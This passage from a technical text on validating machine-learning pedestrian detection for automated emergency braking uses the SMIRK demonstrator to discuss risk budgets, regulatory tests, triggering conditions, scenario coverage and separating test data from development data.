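2. One in ten collisions with a pedestrian is fatal. The budget is therefore 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one collision in 10 million hours.
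3. The car has a dangerous encounter, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, once in 1,000 hours.
4. In 10 million hours there are 10,000 such encounters, and only one of them may end in a collision. The system may therefore miss a pedestrian with a probability of at most 0.0001 per encounter.

The last step assumes that every miss leads to a collision and that every timely detection prevents one. Both assumptions are simplifications, but they are explicit, so a reader can object to them.

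Now suppose that the system misses pedestrians with a probability of 0.00005 in clear weather and 0.001 in rain. If 5 per cent of the dangerous encounters happen in rain, the overall probability is

0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000975,

which is just within the limit. If 10 per cent happen in rain, it is

0.90 × 0.00005 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.000145,

which is 45 per cent over. The system is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about the weather differs. The boundary lies at about 5.3 per cent.

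Developers can also split the budget between components, but how they should split it depends on how the components are connected. In SMIRK, the radar, the network and the safety cage all have to accept a person before the car brakes. A miss by any one of them is enough to cause a collision, so their allowed miss probabilities must add up to no more than 0.0001. With equal shares, the network could miss one encounter in 30,000.

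If a car has two separate detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, and their errors are independent, each may miss 1 per cent of encounters, because both then fail together with a probability of only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in a hundred far more easily than for one in ten thousand. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this kind of decomposition where the system's architecture gives grounds for assuming some statistical independence. But the assumption is fragile. If heavy spray from the road blinds both detectors in one encounter out of 1,000, they fail together at least ten times too often, however good they are in dry weather. Two independent triggers also double the opportunities for ghost braking, whereas SMIRK brakes falsely only if several components are wrong at once.

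SMIRK's own limit cannot be compared with such a budget. If five misses in a row counted as a missed encounter, the probability of one could be anywhere from 1.7 in a million to 7 per cent, depending on how strongly the misses are correlated. The lower value is about a sixtieth of the invented target of 0.0001, and the higher value is 700 times the target. The SMIRK team would need a limit on runs of misses before it could say whether its requirement meets the target.

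For complete vehicles, Ciuffo and colleagues describe two ways to estimate risk in simulation. The manufacturer can run many scenarios with varied parameters and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs in the ODD. It can also replay complete records of real test drives with a new version of the software and estimate how many collisions would have followed and how severe they would have been. Replaying whole drives is useful because the mix of situations comes from real driving rather than an analyst's choices. It also reveals near misses, which engineers can vary and add to the scenario set.

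Either way, the manufacturer gets an overall figure to compare with the threshold. But Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up the residual risks of all scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions, because the relevant failures occur under unusual and rare conditions. They recommend combining the figure with qualitative arguments, which is reasonable because the weights are least certain for the rarest conditions.

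### Adopting a regulator's test

A team can avoid much of this calculation by adopting a regulator's existing test. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission requires the system to avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h with a pedestrian who is in full view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the system must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers may use the test scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates new cars, as guidance.

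Such a test is public and the same for every manufacturer. The developer did not choose it, and an assessor can repeat it. It also settles value judgements that an engineering team would find hard to defend alone. For example, when another vehicle cuts in on a vehicle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes braking of 2.4 m/s², because harder braking could injure people on board. For pedestrians and cyclists, it assumes 6 m/s² even in such a vehicle.

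The test conditions may not match those in which the function has to work. SMIRK's ODD includes speeds of up to 70 km/h and pedestrians who run at almost 15 km/h. Its data contain people moving at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, and of those who cross the road at a right angle, only the slowest are within the Commission's limit of 5 km/h. A version of SMIRK that missed every runner could still pass the test. The requirement for hidden pedestrians is lenient about impact speed, since a car that approaches at 60 km/h and hits the person at 40 km/h complies with it.

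These pedestrian scenarios also test only for missed pedestrians, so a car that braked needlessly for shadows would do very well in them. The US road safety agency NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking included tests for false alarms too, in which the car had to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. But these two situations cannot represent everything that might make a car brake needlessly.

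A pass-or-fail result does not measure the probability of failure. A car that stops for the test pedestrian may have a miss probability of one in a million or one in twenty, and a handful of runs is too few to show which. Ciuffo and colleagues treat fixed tests and the overall risk threshold as separate parts of the demonstration, and the manufacturer has to satisfy both. They regard pass-or-fail logic as suitable for simple scenarios, such as emergency braking for a pedestrian, where the expected response is easy to describe unambiguously. Even in these scenarios, passing a test is only weak evidence that a system is safe, although failing one is strong evidence that it is unsafe.

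Regulators sometimes leave the criteria open as well. The March 2026 amendment added detailed test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The function must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, but the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. In June 2026 WP.29 (2026), the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which sets uniform provisions for approving automated driving systems. Because these rules change, a team that relies on a regulator's test should record which version it used.

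### Objections to thresholds

A system can meet an overall threshold while working badly in some conditions or for some groups of people. In the rain example, the system that passes has 5 per cent of its encounters in rain but more than half of its collisions, because it is 20 times as likely to fail to detect a pedestrian in rain as in clear weather. Similarly, if a new brake reduced collisions with adults from 100 to 50 a year but increased collisions with children from 10 to 15, the total would fall from 110 to 65. The brake would satisfy GAMAB and positive risk balance even though it made children less safe.

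The obvious remedy is to set a limit for each group and condition in addition to the overall one. With a ceiling of 0.0005 in any weather, the system in the example would fail regardless of how often it rained. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo organises its acceptance criteria along several dimensions, including the severity of the possible outcome, the vehicle's role in the conflict and whether a criterion applies to single events or aggregated results. Engineers can then see which combinations of these have no criterion. However, each separate limit needs its own evidence. Eight types of pedestrian in four kinds of weather and three kinds of light make 96 combinations, and some will be too rare to test well. A team has to choose the groups that matter before it sees the results, and explain the choice.

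Critics can also say that a risk budget is guesswork with decimal places. The miss probability of a system is something engineers can measure, but the frequency of dangerous encounters and the share that happen in rain are estimates about the world. In the example, these estimates decide the outcome:

| Share of encounters in rain | Hours between dangerous encounters | Miss probability per encounter | Collisions in 10 million hours |
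|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.0000975 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.000145 | 1.45 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.0000975 | 1.95 |

Analysts can also easily use the wrong estimate. Suppose it rains during 5 per cent of driving time, and dangerous encounters are twice as frequent in rain because pedestrians hurry and drivers see less. Then 9.5 per cent of dangerous encounters happen in rain, and the system fails, but an analyst who used the 5 per cent figure from a weather service would have passed it.

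Ciuffo and colleagues concede much of this. Accident and traffic data are hard to break down by the conditions of a particular ODD, databases record severity differently, and the worst events are too rare for good statistics. Where suitable data do not exist, they allow expert judgement. But uncertainty about the inputs is a reason to vary them, which a budget allows. If the team is unsure whether rain accounts for 5 or 15 per cent of encounters, it can require the system to pass at 15 per cent. The miss probability in rain would then have to fall from 0.001 to about 0.0004. After release, data from the road can replace the estimate. The European Commission requires such data from manufacturers who deviate from its listed scenario parameters, to support the assumptions they made instead. A team that borrows a threshold or relies on a fixed test also makes assumptions about exposure, but has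 not written them down.

A more technical objection is that a target for a component may have little to do with harm. A miss rate, for example, ignores whether the misses are consecutive. Engineers can check a target for this weakness before they have a network to test. To simulate a detector that only just meets the requirement, they take the true positions of the pedestrians and delete some of them at the permitted rate. They then run the complete system with this detector, deleting positions at random in one set of runs and in long sequences just before a collision in another. If the car hits people in the second set, the requirement needs a limit on consecutive misses, and testing against it would not have revealed this. For SMIRK, this experiment would have shown whether 93 per cent is enough, which tests with the network could not show because it scored 96.1 per cent.

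The suspicion that someone adjusted the threshold to fit the results is the hardest to dispel. SMIRK's published tests allow more failed image sequences than its requirements do, and Shahbeigi and colleagues relaxed the calculated limit for their lane detector partly because of validation results. Neither change proves bad faith. Engineers may learn something during a project that justifies revising a requirement, for example that another component will catch a certain kind of error. But the reason for the revision should be one that would have been just as convincing if the results had been different. "The network cannot do better" does not meet this standard. It may be a reason to lower the function's speed limit or not to release it, but it does not change how many misses are safe.

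An assessor can reconstruct the order of events if a team fixes and dates the threshold and its derivation before anyone runs the model on the verification data, and logs every later change with its date and reason. The SMIRK team kept its specifications in a public repository, and Borg and colleagues note that each change after the formal inspection of the requirements is traceable there. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the wider concern that safety cases tend to collect favourable information, and they give this as one motive for publishing Waymo's approach separately from its results. Publishing the method restricts what a company can later claim to have intended, and publishing the numerical thresholds as well would restrict it further.

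The EU's new rules for valet parking show how a threshold can depend on the system's abilities even if nobody adjusts it afterwards. Several of the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition would let a manufacturer whose function cannot detect a toddler specify a larger child and pass the test with it. The approval authority does not have to accept this, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can require additional scenarios. It could also cite the older part of the regulation, which calls for special attention to children and prams in parking facilities.

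## Choosing triggering conditions and turning them into test scenarios

An emergency brake can stay within every threshold in tests with ordinarily dressed pedestrians and still fail to brake for a road worker. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests that point to this risk in two production cars. Researchers at IIHS, an American road safety institute, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a crossing dummy and varied its clothes and the street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial. With low beams, the other two cars reduced their speed by these averages:

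| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The strips were on the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' clothing. They help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy wearing them, and IIHS does not know why. The AASHTO Journal article *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in night tests by the motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility clothing helped some cars detect the pedestrian but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

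An engineer who lists obvious triggering conditions for a camera, such as rain, fog and darkness, would not think of high-visibility clothing.

### From a sensor's limits to a confirmed triggering condition

ISO 21448 uses the term *potential triggering condition* for a condition that might set off a hazardous reaction but has not yet been shown to do so. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, describe a procedure for finding such conditions and checking them:

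1. Describe the function and its ODD in numbers, such as top speed, sensor range and braking power.
2. Divide the function into sensing, recognition, decision and actuation, and list the limits of each part.
3. Go through a catalogue of conditions and note which of them could push a part to its limit, and which hazard would follow.
4. Add one of these conditions to the nominal scenario, in which the function works under ideal conditions.
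5. Run both scenarios, compare the indicators, and modify the function if the difference is unacceptable.

The analysts applied this to a driving robot that brakes for stationary objects, which it detects with four laser scanners (lidars). Heavy snow could shorten the scanners' range so much that the robot notices an obstacle too late. Fog droplets could look like an object and cause needless braking. Heavy rain could be a hazard even if it doesn't affect the sensors, because a wet surface lengthens the braking distance. The analysts need the division into parts to catch cases like the wet road, which a team that looked only at the detector would overlook.

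A triggering condition such as "heavy snow" has to be translated into parameters before a simulator can run it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done in a commercial test program. Following a British standard, the paper defines heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 metres. A more detailed definition adds illumination between 1 and 2,000 lux and multiplies the friction of the asphalt by 0.8. Night is defined as less than 1 lux, which conflicts with the illumination range for heavy snow. If a tester selects both conditions, the program uses the more restrictive value.

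Comparing the results with those from the nominal scenario then shows whether a potential triggering condition is a real one. This works only if the function succeeds in the nominal scenario. If IIHS had used black clothes without street lighting as the nominal case for the Honda, reflective strips would have appeared harmless, because the car did not slow down even without them. With 20 lux of street lighting, the effect is visible because adding the strips lowers the speed reduction from 39 per cent to zero.

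Expósito Jiménez and colleagues recommend adding only one condition at a time in the first round, because this makes it easy to see what caused a failure. But the effect of a condition may depend on the others. The reflective jacket made the Mazda brake more in the dark (53 per cent instead of 30) and less under 20 lux (62 per cent instead of 84). Whether the jacket counts as a triggering condition therefore depends on the lighting in the nominal scenario, so engineers have to test at least some combinations.

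### Where the candidates come from

The search for triggering conditions usually starts with experts. They know how a lidar works and can predict that a shiny surface will deflect its beam. They are less good at predicting which conditions will cause a neural network to make errors, because those errors need not follow from the physics of the sensor.

Many teams therefore supplement the experts' memory with an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary of everything that can occur in a scenario and how the parts relate. A common version has six layers, from the road itself through roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, and moving objects to the weather and digital information. *Ontology based test generation* presents two algorithms that convert an ontology into a list of parameters and values and then combine these into scenarios. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde,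 Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) combines the six layers with 21 things an automated vehicle has to be able to do, such as changing lanes or docking at a loading bay. This exposes gaps in testing, such as untested lane changes in fog. But the generated tests can combine only what people have put into the ontology. If it lists "high-visibility jacket" as a type of clothing, it would not lead to a test with strips on the arms and legs.

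Accident data can reveal conditions that matter in traffic, including ones nobody predicted. According to IIHS, pedestrian automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, where most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. This is strong evidence that darkness is a triggering condition for many systems. But accident data become available only after people have been hurt, and these data do not identify which feature of a dark road causes the sensors to fail. A controlled experiment revealed the effect of the reflective strips.

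Recorded drives are available earlier, and a team can search them for failures that its experts cannot explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, do this at Bosch with about 20,000 labelled instances from lidar recordings, mostly from European motorways. Two experts first draw a network of causes. For example, an object might be missed because another object hides it, because it is only partly in view or because of how it reflects light. The researchers then use part of the data to estimate the probability of a miss for each combination of these causes.

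The program next looks for instances in the remaining data whose outcome was improbable under this model, such as a failure to detect an object in full view. At a significance level of 5 per cent, roughly one instance in 20 should look improbable by chance. If a scene contains a larger share, the program passes it to the experts, who look for something the model lacks. In one scene, the possible explanations include cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels. The experts add the new condition to the model and have a reason to keep it if fewer scenes then remain unexplained.

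This is one of the few methods that can add a condition nobody had listed. A person still has to recognise the pattern, and testing the new condition requires labels for it. The method cannot find conditions that the cars never encountered while recording.

In a simulator, a search algorithm can look for collisions directly. It runs random scenarios, scores each by how close the car came to hitting someone, varies the worst ones slightly and repeats. Borg and colleagues describe earlier searches of this kind on PeVi, the system whose architecture SMIRK follows. The searches used a fast approximate model to avoid unnecessary simulations, and a later version added decision trees that describe the regions of the parameter space where failures cluster. These descriptions help engineers more than a list of crashes does, because they suggest what to fix.

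Search is good at finding dangerous values within a known range, such as the walking speed at which a pedestrian reaches the car's path just too late for the car to avoid a collision. Testers have to choose what to vary beforehand, so a search over speeds and angles will never reveal a problem with reflective clothing. The number of collisions found also doesn't indicate how often they would happen on the road, because the algorithm concentrates on bad cases. The SMIRK team tested a regular grid of values instead. Borg and colleagues consider a grid a necessary starting point for a safety argument and search a useful complement for finding weaknesses.

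Researchers have also recently used language models to generate scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes two models, run on a laptop, that designed scenarios for a simulated robot. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One model wrote a scenario from descriptions of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, and the other criticised it. The robot then attempted the revised scenario 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached under 75 per cent of the tiles on average, the program prompted the models for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompted them for different ones.

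Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed and collided more often in the language models' scenarios. In one of them, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 144 times in 50 runs. But the models' scenarios covered less of the space of possible layouts. They tended to have regular patterns and usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for both. The random generators varied these numbers, so some of the difference in failures and collisions may come simply from the models' rooms being more crowded. A third generator that always placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random would have shown how much of the difference was due to crowding.

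The models' descriptions also did not reliably indicate how dangerous a scenario was. One layout described as blocking the most direct routes caused no collisions. Some scenarios contained more than 10 obstacles despite the instructions, so a team that uses language models this way needs an ordinary program to reject scenarios outside the ODD. The experiment involved no car or moving obstacles. Its results support using language models to add difficult cases to a random or systematic set, as Hodge and colleagues also suggest.

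### Finding the intensity at which a condition becomes triggering

Rain does not suddenly become dangerous when a weather service calls it heavy. Testers need to know how much rain, noise or darkness the function can tolerate, and for some conditions they can calculate it. The driving robot starts to brake at the distance

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b),

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the highest acceleration it might still have during that time and b its braking deceleration. With the published values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², this comes to 40 metres. If the robot drives at a constant speed, it actually needs only 33 metres, so it has some margin on a slippery road. If its deceleration falls by a fifth, in line with the friction factor of 0.8 for heavy snow, it stops after 38 metres and avoids the obstacle. It hits the obstacle once its deceleration is below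 about 3.7 m/s². The visibility limit for heavy snow is even further from the critical value, because a robot that needs 40 metres can cope with a visibility of 500. A test at the edge of the official definition would therefore find nothing wrong, while denser snow might blind the scanners completely.

No such formula exists for a neural network, so testers have to increase the intensity step by step and measure the result. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) did this with Alpamayo R1, an open model with ten billion parameters that turns camera images into a planned path and a written reason for it. The study degraded the images from 1,996 clips of real driving in eight ways: random noise at four strengths (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and artificial fog at two densities. It then compared the 15,968 degraded runs with runs on the clean images.

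Their indicator was the average distance between the planned path and the correct one. They set the noise limit at the highest tested strength at which this error stayed less than 15 per cent above its value for clean images. For all clips together, the limit was 50. They then calculated it separately for each driving situation, together with the share of high-severity failures, which is explained below:

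| Situation | Clips | Noise limit (σ) | 95% confidence interval | High-severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |

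Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit for all situations is too strict for some and too lax for others. They found that busy intersections were not the most sensitive to noise, and they explain that traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy image, while keeping a precise distance from a lane marking depends on fine detail.

The differences between the limits are less certain than the table suggests, because the intervals overlap. For the clips with a known situation, the average error at the highest noise level, 70, was 2.214 metres, and the permitted error was 2.209. An average error half a centimetre smaller would have raised the overall limit from 50 to 70. The limits also move in steps of 20 because Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested no levels in between. They tested none above 70 either, so the limits of 70 might be higher.

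A percentage budget also allows more added error in situations where the model is already inaccurate. With clean images, its average error is 1.31 metres when keeping the lane and 2.47 metres at stop signals, so the budget allows noise to add 20 centimetres in the first case and 37 in the second. This could explain part of the difference in the limits, although passing has the highest limit with a budget of only 23 centimetres. For a safety case, a budget in centimetres would be easier to connect to harm.

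The last column of the table shows how severely the model fails. In 5,443 of the degraded runs, the model gave a different written reason for its plan than with the clean image, and its path shifted about five times as far as in the other runs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a statistical model to sort these shifts into six bands and classed the two largest as high-severity. A stop signal allows more noise than lane keeping but has about four times the share of high-severity failures, presumably because the model either stops or drives on. They propose that the ODD include limits on both noise and the share of high-severity failures for each situation. They leave the value of the severity limit open because it would depend on a decision about acceptable risk.

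Such a limit should also account for how often the model changes its plan. It does so in about 25 per cent of the degraded runs at stop signals and 36 per cent of those at intersections. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives severe failures in 2.9 per cent of all degraded runs at stop signals and 3.1 per cent at intersections, so intersections are slightly worse overall.

The study covers one model on recorded clips, where a bad plan doesn't affect the next image and can't cause a crash. A large shift in the path is therefore only a proxy for danger. But any team with a simulator can use the method and measure collisions and impact speeds instead. The team should test several intensities even after finding a failure. The Honda braked best for white clothes under 10 lux of street lighting and less well under both 0 and 20, so a tester who assumed that more light always helps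 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from two measurements.

### Reducing the number of combinations

The SMIRK team had no weather to vary, but the number of possible scenarios was still too large to simulate them all. The team divided each parameter into *equivalence classes*, which are ranges of values within which testers expect the system to behave in the same way. For pedestrians, it chose six parameters:

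- Starting point: left of the road, in the middle, or right of it.
- Distance from the car: under 25 metres, 25 to 50, or more.
- Appearance: six of the simulator's figures, including a child and a road worker.
- Walking speed: 0, 1 or 3 metres per second.
- Direction: towards the car, away from it, straight across, or one of two diagonals.
- Speed of the car: under 10 metres per second, 10 to 15, or 15 to 20.

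This makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. The objects that might cause ghost braking have no direction parameter and come in four shapes, which makes 324. Borg and colleagues used *pairwise testing* to reduce these numbers to 25 and 13. A pairwise set contains every value of each parameter together with every value of every other parameter at least once. An example with three parameters of two values each needs four tests instead of eight:

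| Test | Clothes | Street lighting | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | off | standing |
| 2 | black | on | crossing |
| 3 | reflective | off | crossing |
| 4 | reflective | on | standing |

Each of the 12 possible pairs, such as reflective clothes with the lighting on, appears in one of the rows. If a car always fails to brake for reflective clothes, two of the four tests reveal it. If it fails only for reflective clothes in the dark, test 3 reveals it. But if it fails only for a person in black who crosses in the dark, all four tests pass, because the failure needs three values at once and no row combines them.

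Testers can guard against such failures by covering every combination of three parameter values, but this requires many scenarios. SMIRK's pedestrian parameters have 1,062 such combinations, and each scenario includes 20, so 25 scenarios cover fewer than half of them. Covering them all would take at least 90 scenarios. A team can investigate how many parameters have to coincide before a system fails. *Analysing experimental results* does this for two emergency braking systems, using crashes that a search algorithm had found. Combining the two methods this way is sensible, because the search results can show how many parameters the systematic tests need to combine.

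A pairwise set can miss failures for other reasons too. A car might fail only when the pedestrian is 31 metres away, but the testers might use 40 metres to represent the whole range of distances that includes 31. The SMIRK team reduced this risk a little by repeating each scenario with its numbers randomly changed by up to 10 per cent. The tests will probably also miss a failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred. Because the scenarios are not a random sample of traffic, the share of failures among them cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on the road.

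SMIRK's published scenarios do not achieve full pairwise coverage, although Borg and colleagues state that they do. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them, so 25 scenarios are too few. The list includes 21 of the 30. Some other pairs are missing for a good reason, since a person who starts beside the road and walks parallel to it will never be in the car's way. But the list also omits a child walking towards the car in the middle of the road, who would be in its way. The road worker never stands still or starts in the middle of the road, where road workers often are.

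The 13 object scenarios have a similar gap. The team listed stationary objects and objects in the middle of the road among the classes, but in every published scenario the object starts at the side and moves across. SMIRK is therefore tested with cones that slide across the road, but never with a cone standing in its lane. Results from these 38 scenarios don't cover the omitted cases. A short script that counts the missing pairs would have found these gaps before the first simulation.

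### When a team may exclude a condition

SMIRK's ODD excludes most of the triggering conditions in this section, such as rain, fog and darkness. The remaining conditions are the pedestrian's appearance, size, distance and movement, and partial views when somebody enters or leaves the camera's field of view. Restricting the ODD this way was reasonable for a demonstrator with a complete safety case. In a product, it would raise the question of whether excluding the other conditions had solved the problem.

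The SOTIF loop allows other modifications besides restricting the function. Patel and Jung consider a lidar detector that misses its performance target in a new condition. The supplier can use a different detection threshold for that condition, provided the car receives a signal indicating when the condition applies, or look for one threshold that works in all conditions. The car maker can restrict the ODD or the function, or compensate in another part of the system, such as tracking or motion planning.

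A restriction is useful only if the car can detect when it has reached the boundary. The car can easily check its speed, and it can measure rain with a suitable sensor. Excluding pedestrians in reflective strips would be pointless, because a car that could recognise them reliably could also brake for them. SMIRK's published architecture has no component that checks the weather or counts the people on the road. At dusk, its safety cage might reject the images as unfamiliar, which would detect the departure from the ODD but also cause SMIRK to miss a pedestrian.

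The team also has to consider what happens outside the boundary. A driverless taxi can stay parked during a snowstorm, so nobody is exposed to the risk, whereas an emergency brake that stops working at night leaves the driver on the same road without help. The loss of the brake may still be acceptable if the driver knows about it, but the manufacturer can no longer count the lives it would save at night as a benefit.

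A carelessly worded ODD can exclude more than intended. SMIRK's ODD allows no objects except a single pedestrian. Read literally, it excludes every traffic cone, so braking for one would not count against the system. The team sensibly tested with cones and boxes anyway, which its data specification says can still appear. A clear ODD would have listed these objects.

### Coverage and the conditions nobody has listed

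The share of code that tests execute, often used to measure how thorough they are, has little meaning for a neural network, which performs much the same calculations for every image. The US standards institute NIST suggests instead measuring the share of all possible combinations of input values that appear in the tests. For example, SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios cover 70 per cent of the pairs of appearance and direction. This measure is easy to calculate and draws attention to missing combinations.

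Coverage of combinations treats all combinations as equally important, although in traffic they are not. A team could raise its coverage by adding rare and harmless pairs while leaving out the standing road worker. Shinde and colleagues propose a score for the coverage of driving behaviours as future work, which would at least show whether each manoeuvre has been tested in the conditions that make it difficult. They also point out that for highly automated vehicles, the number of scenarios needed for statistical evidence remains well above the number that anyone can compute. A safety case should therefore present coverage of combinations as a substitute for that larger number.

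These coverage measures all depend on the list of parameters. A team that never thought of clothing can reach 100 per cent coverage without testing it. If the team later added clothing to the list, its coverage would fall even though its knowledge had improved. An assessor should therefore ask how the team drew up the list and when anyone last added to it.

*Capture–recapture*, a technique that biologists use to count animals, might help to estimate how many triggering conditions are missing. The SMIRK team used it to estimate how many problems remained in its requirements after several reviewers had inspected them independently. Suppose that two groups search for triggering conditions separately. One finds 20, the other 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's conditions, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are half of the total.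 There would then be about 30 conditions, of which the groups have found 25.

The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that all conditions are equally easy to find, but neither is likely to be true. Two groups of engineers with the same training will think of the same kinds of weather, and the large overlap between their lists will make the estimated number of missing conditions too low. The comparison is more informative if the lists come from different methods, such as an expert workshop and a review of unexplained failures in recorded drives.

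## Building separate test splits and testing the model on them

Once a team has listed the conditions to test, it needs images of those conditions that the network wasn't trained on. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, enough to learn many details of particular training images, so a good score on those images is poor evidence that it will recognise people who aren't in them. Teams therefore divide their data before training starts and decide who may use each part.

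### Who may use which data

Developers can use the development data however they like. They train the network on most of it and use the rest, called the validation part, to compare versions and choose settings. For example, SMIRK's network gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and only boxes above a threshold count as detections. Borg and colleagues report that the developers set this threshold at 0.448 because it produced false positives in 0.1 per cent of the 27,843 validation images, which is the limit in the requirements.

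The internal test data are for checking a candidate on images not used in training. Developers also see these results, and if they dislike them, they change something and test again. After a few rounds, the candidate fits the internal test data partly because the developers kept adjusting it until it did. The verification data are for testing the version the team wants to release, and no developer should see them, or any result on them, before that version is tested.

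Keeping developers away from the verification data guards against honest selection errors as well as dishonesty. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions of a network, each of which would miss ten people in a test split on average. The actual counts vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically miss about five. A team that keeps this version and reports its result has halved the apparent miss rate without improving the network. An outsider who tests one version once can't make this mistake. Outsiders also read a requirement without knowing what the developers had in mind when they built for it.

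In the SMIRK project, Semcon led the development of the network with support from RISE, and engineers from Infotiv led the verification. Borg and colleagues state that the Infotiv engineers had no part in developing the model and that nobody used the verification data during development. But Semcon and Infotiv were project partners and their staff wrote the paper together, so the verifiers shared an interest in the development work's success.

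At the chosen confidence threshold, the network produced exactly the permitted 0.1 per cent of false positives on the validation images, but 0.42 per cent on the internal test data and 0.21 per cent on the verification data. Without these two separate datasets, a team would have wrongly believed that its detector met the requirement.

### Generating the images and splitting them by figure

The SMIRK team wrote scripts that move one human figure at a time through the simulated scene while a stationary car takes ten images per second. For figures crossing the road, four speeds, seven angles and ten distances make 280 scenarios from the left and 280 from the right. For figures walking parallel to the road, four speeds and seven sideways positions make 28 scenarios towards the car and 28 away from it. This gives 616 scenarios per figure and 4,928 for the simulator's eight figures. Another 100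 scenarios show objects that should not trigger braking. In these, five shapes cross at a right angle and a fixed speed, from two sides and ten distances.

The team then assigned whole figures and shapes to the splits:

| Split | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | casual man, business casual woman, business man | cylinder |
| Internal test | casual woman, business casual man | sphere, cone |
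| Verification | business woman, boy, road worker | cube, pyramid |

Distributing the images at random would have invalidated the test, though it would have been easier. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves 10 centimetres between two images, so nearly every test image would have had a near-copy in the training data. The team avoided such near-copies between the training and validation parts of the development data by keeping each video together. But the same three people appear in both parts, so a network that had only learned what those three look like would still do well, and only a split by figure tests whether it recognises somebody new.

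Verification tests the network on little more than new people, because every split has the same road, the same sky and the same 616 paths for people to follow. A manufacturer with real recordings would also have to separate the splits by place and day, or the network could score better by recognising a street.

The scripts also leave all three splits without anyone standing still. One of the team's data requirements calls for people at every pace "from standing still up to running at 15km/h", but the slowest speed in the scripts is 1 metre per second. Borg and colleagues support their claim that the data meet this requirement with a plot of box shapes, whose variety indicates walking and running but not standing. In the verification data, the slices for walkers and runners together account for every image from the pedestrian scenarios, which confirms that nobody stands still.

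The weakness Borg and colleagues stress most is the lack of good *negative examples*, images of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records dogs, bins, bushes and road signs without anyone planning to include them, but a simulator shows only what somebody has put there. The shapes used as negative examples in SMIRK's data are plain grey solids, according to AI Sweden's web page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*. In the development data, 1.75 per cent of the images show an empty road and 0.23 per cent a cylinder. Even these few cylinders proved essential for teaching the network to tell people from shapes. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify negative examples for simulated data is an open question.

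### The results with and without the safety cage

Infotiv's engineers tested the network alone and then with the safety cage. The table shows the results for the four requirements with percentage limits.

| Indicator | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
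| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model met the position requirement, with a largest error of 12.8 centimetres against a limit of 50. Processing speed has no result here because testers can measure it only in the running system.

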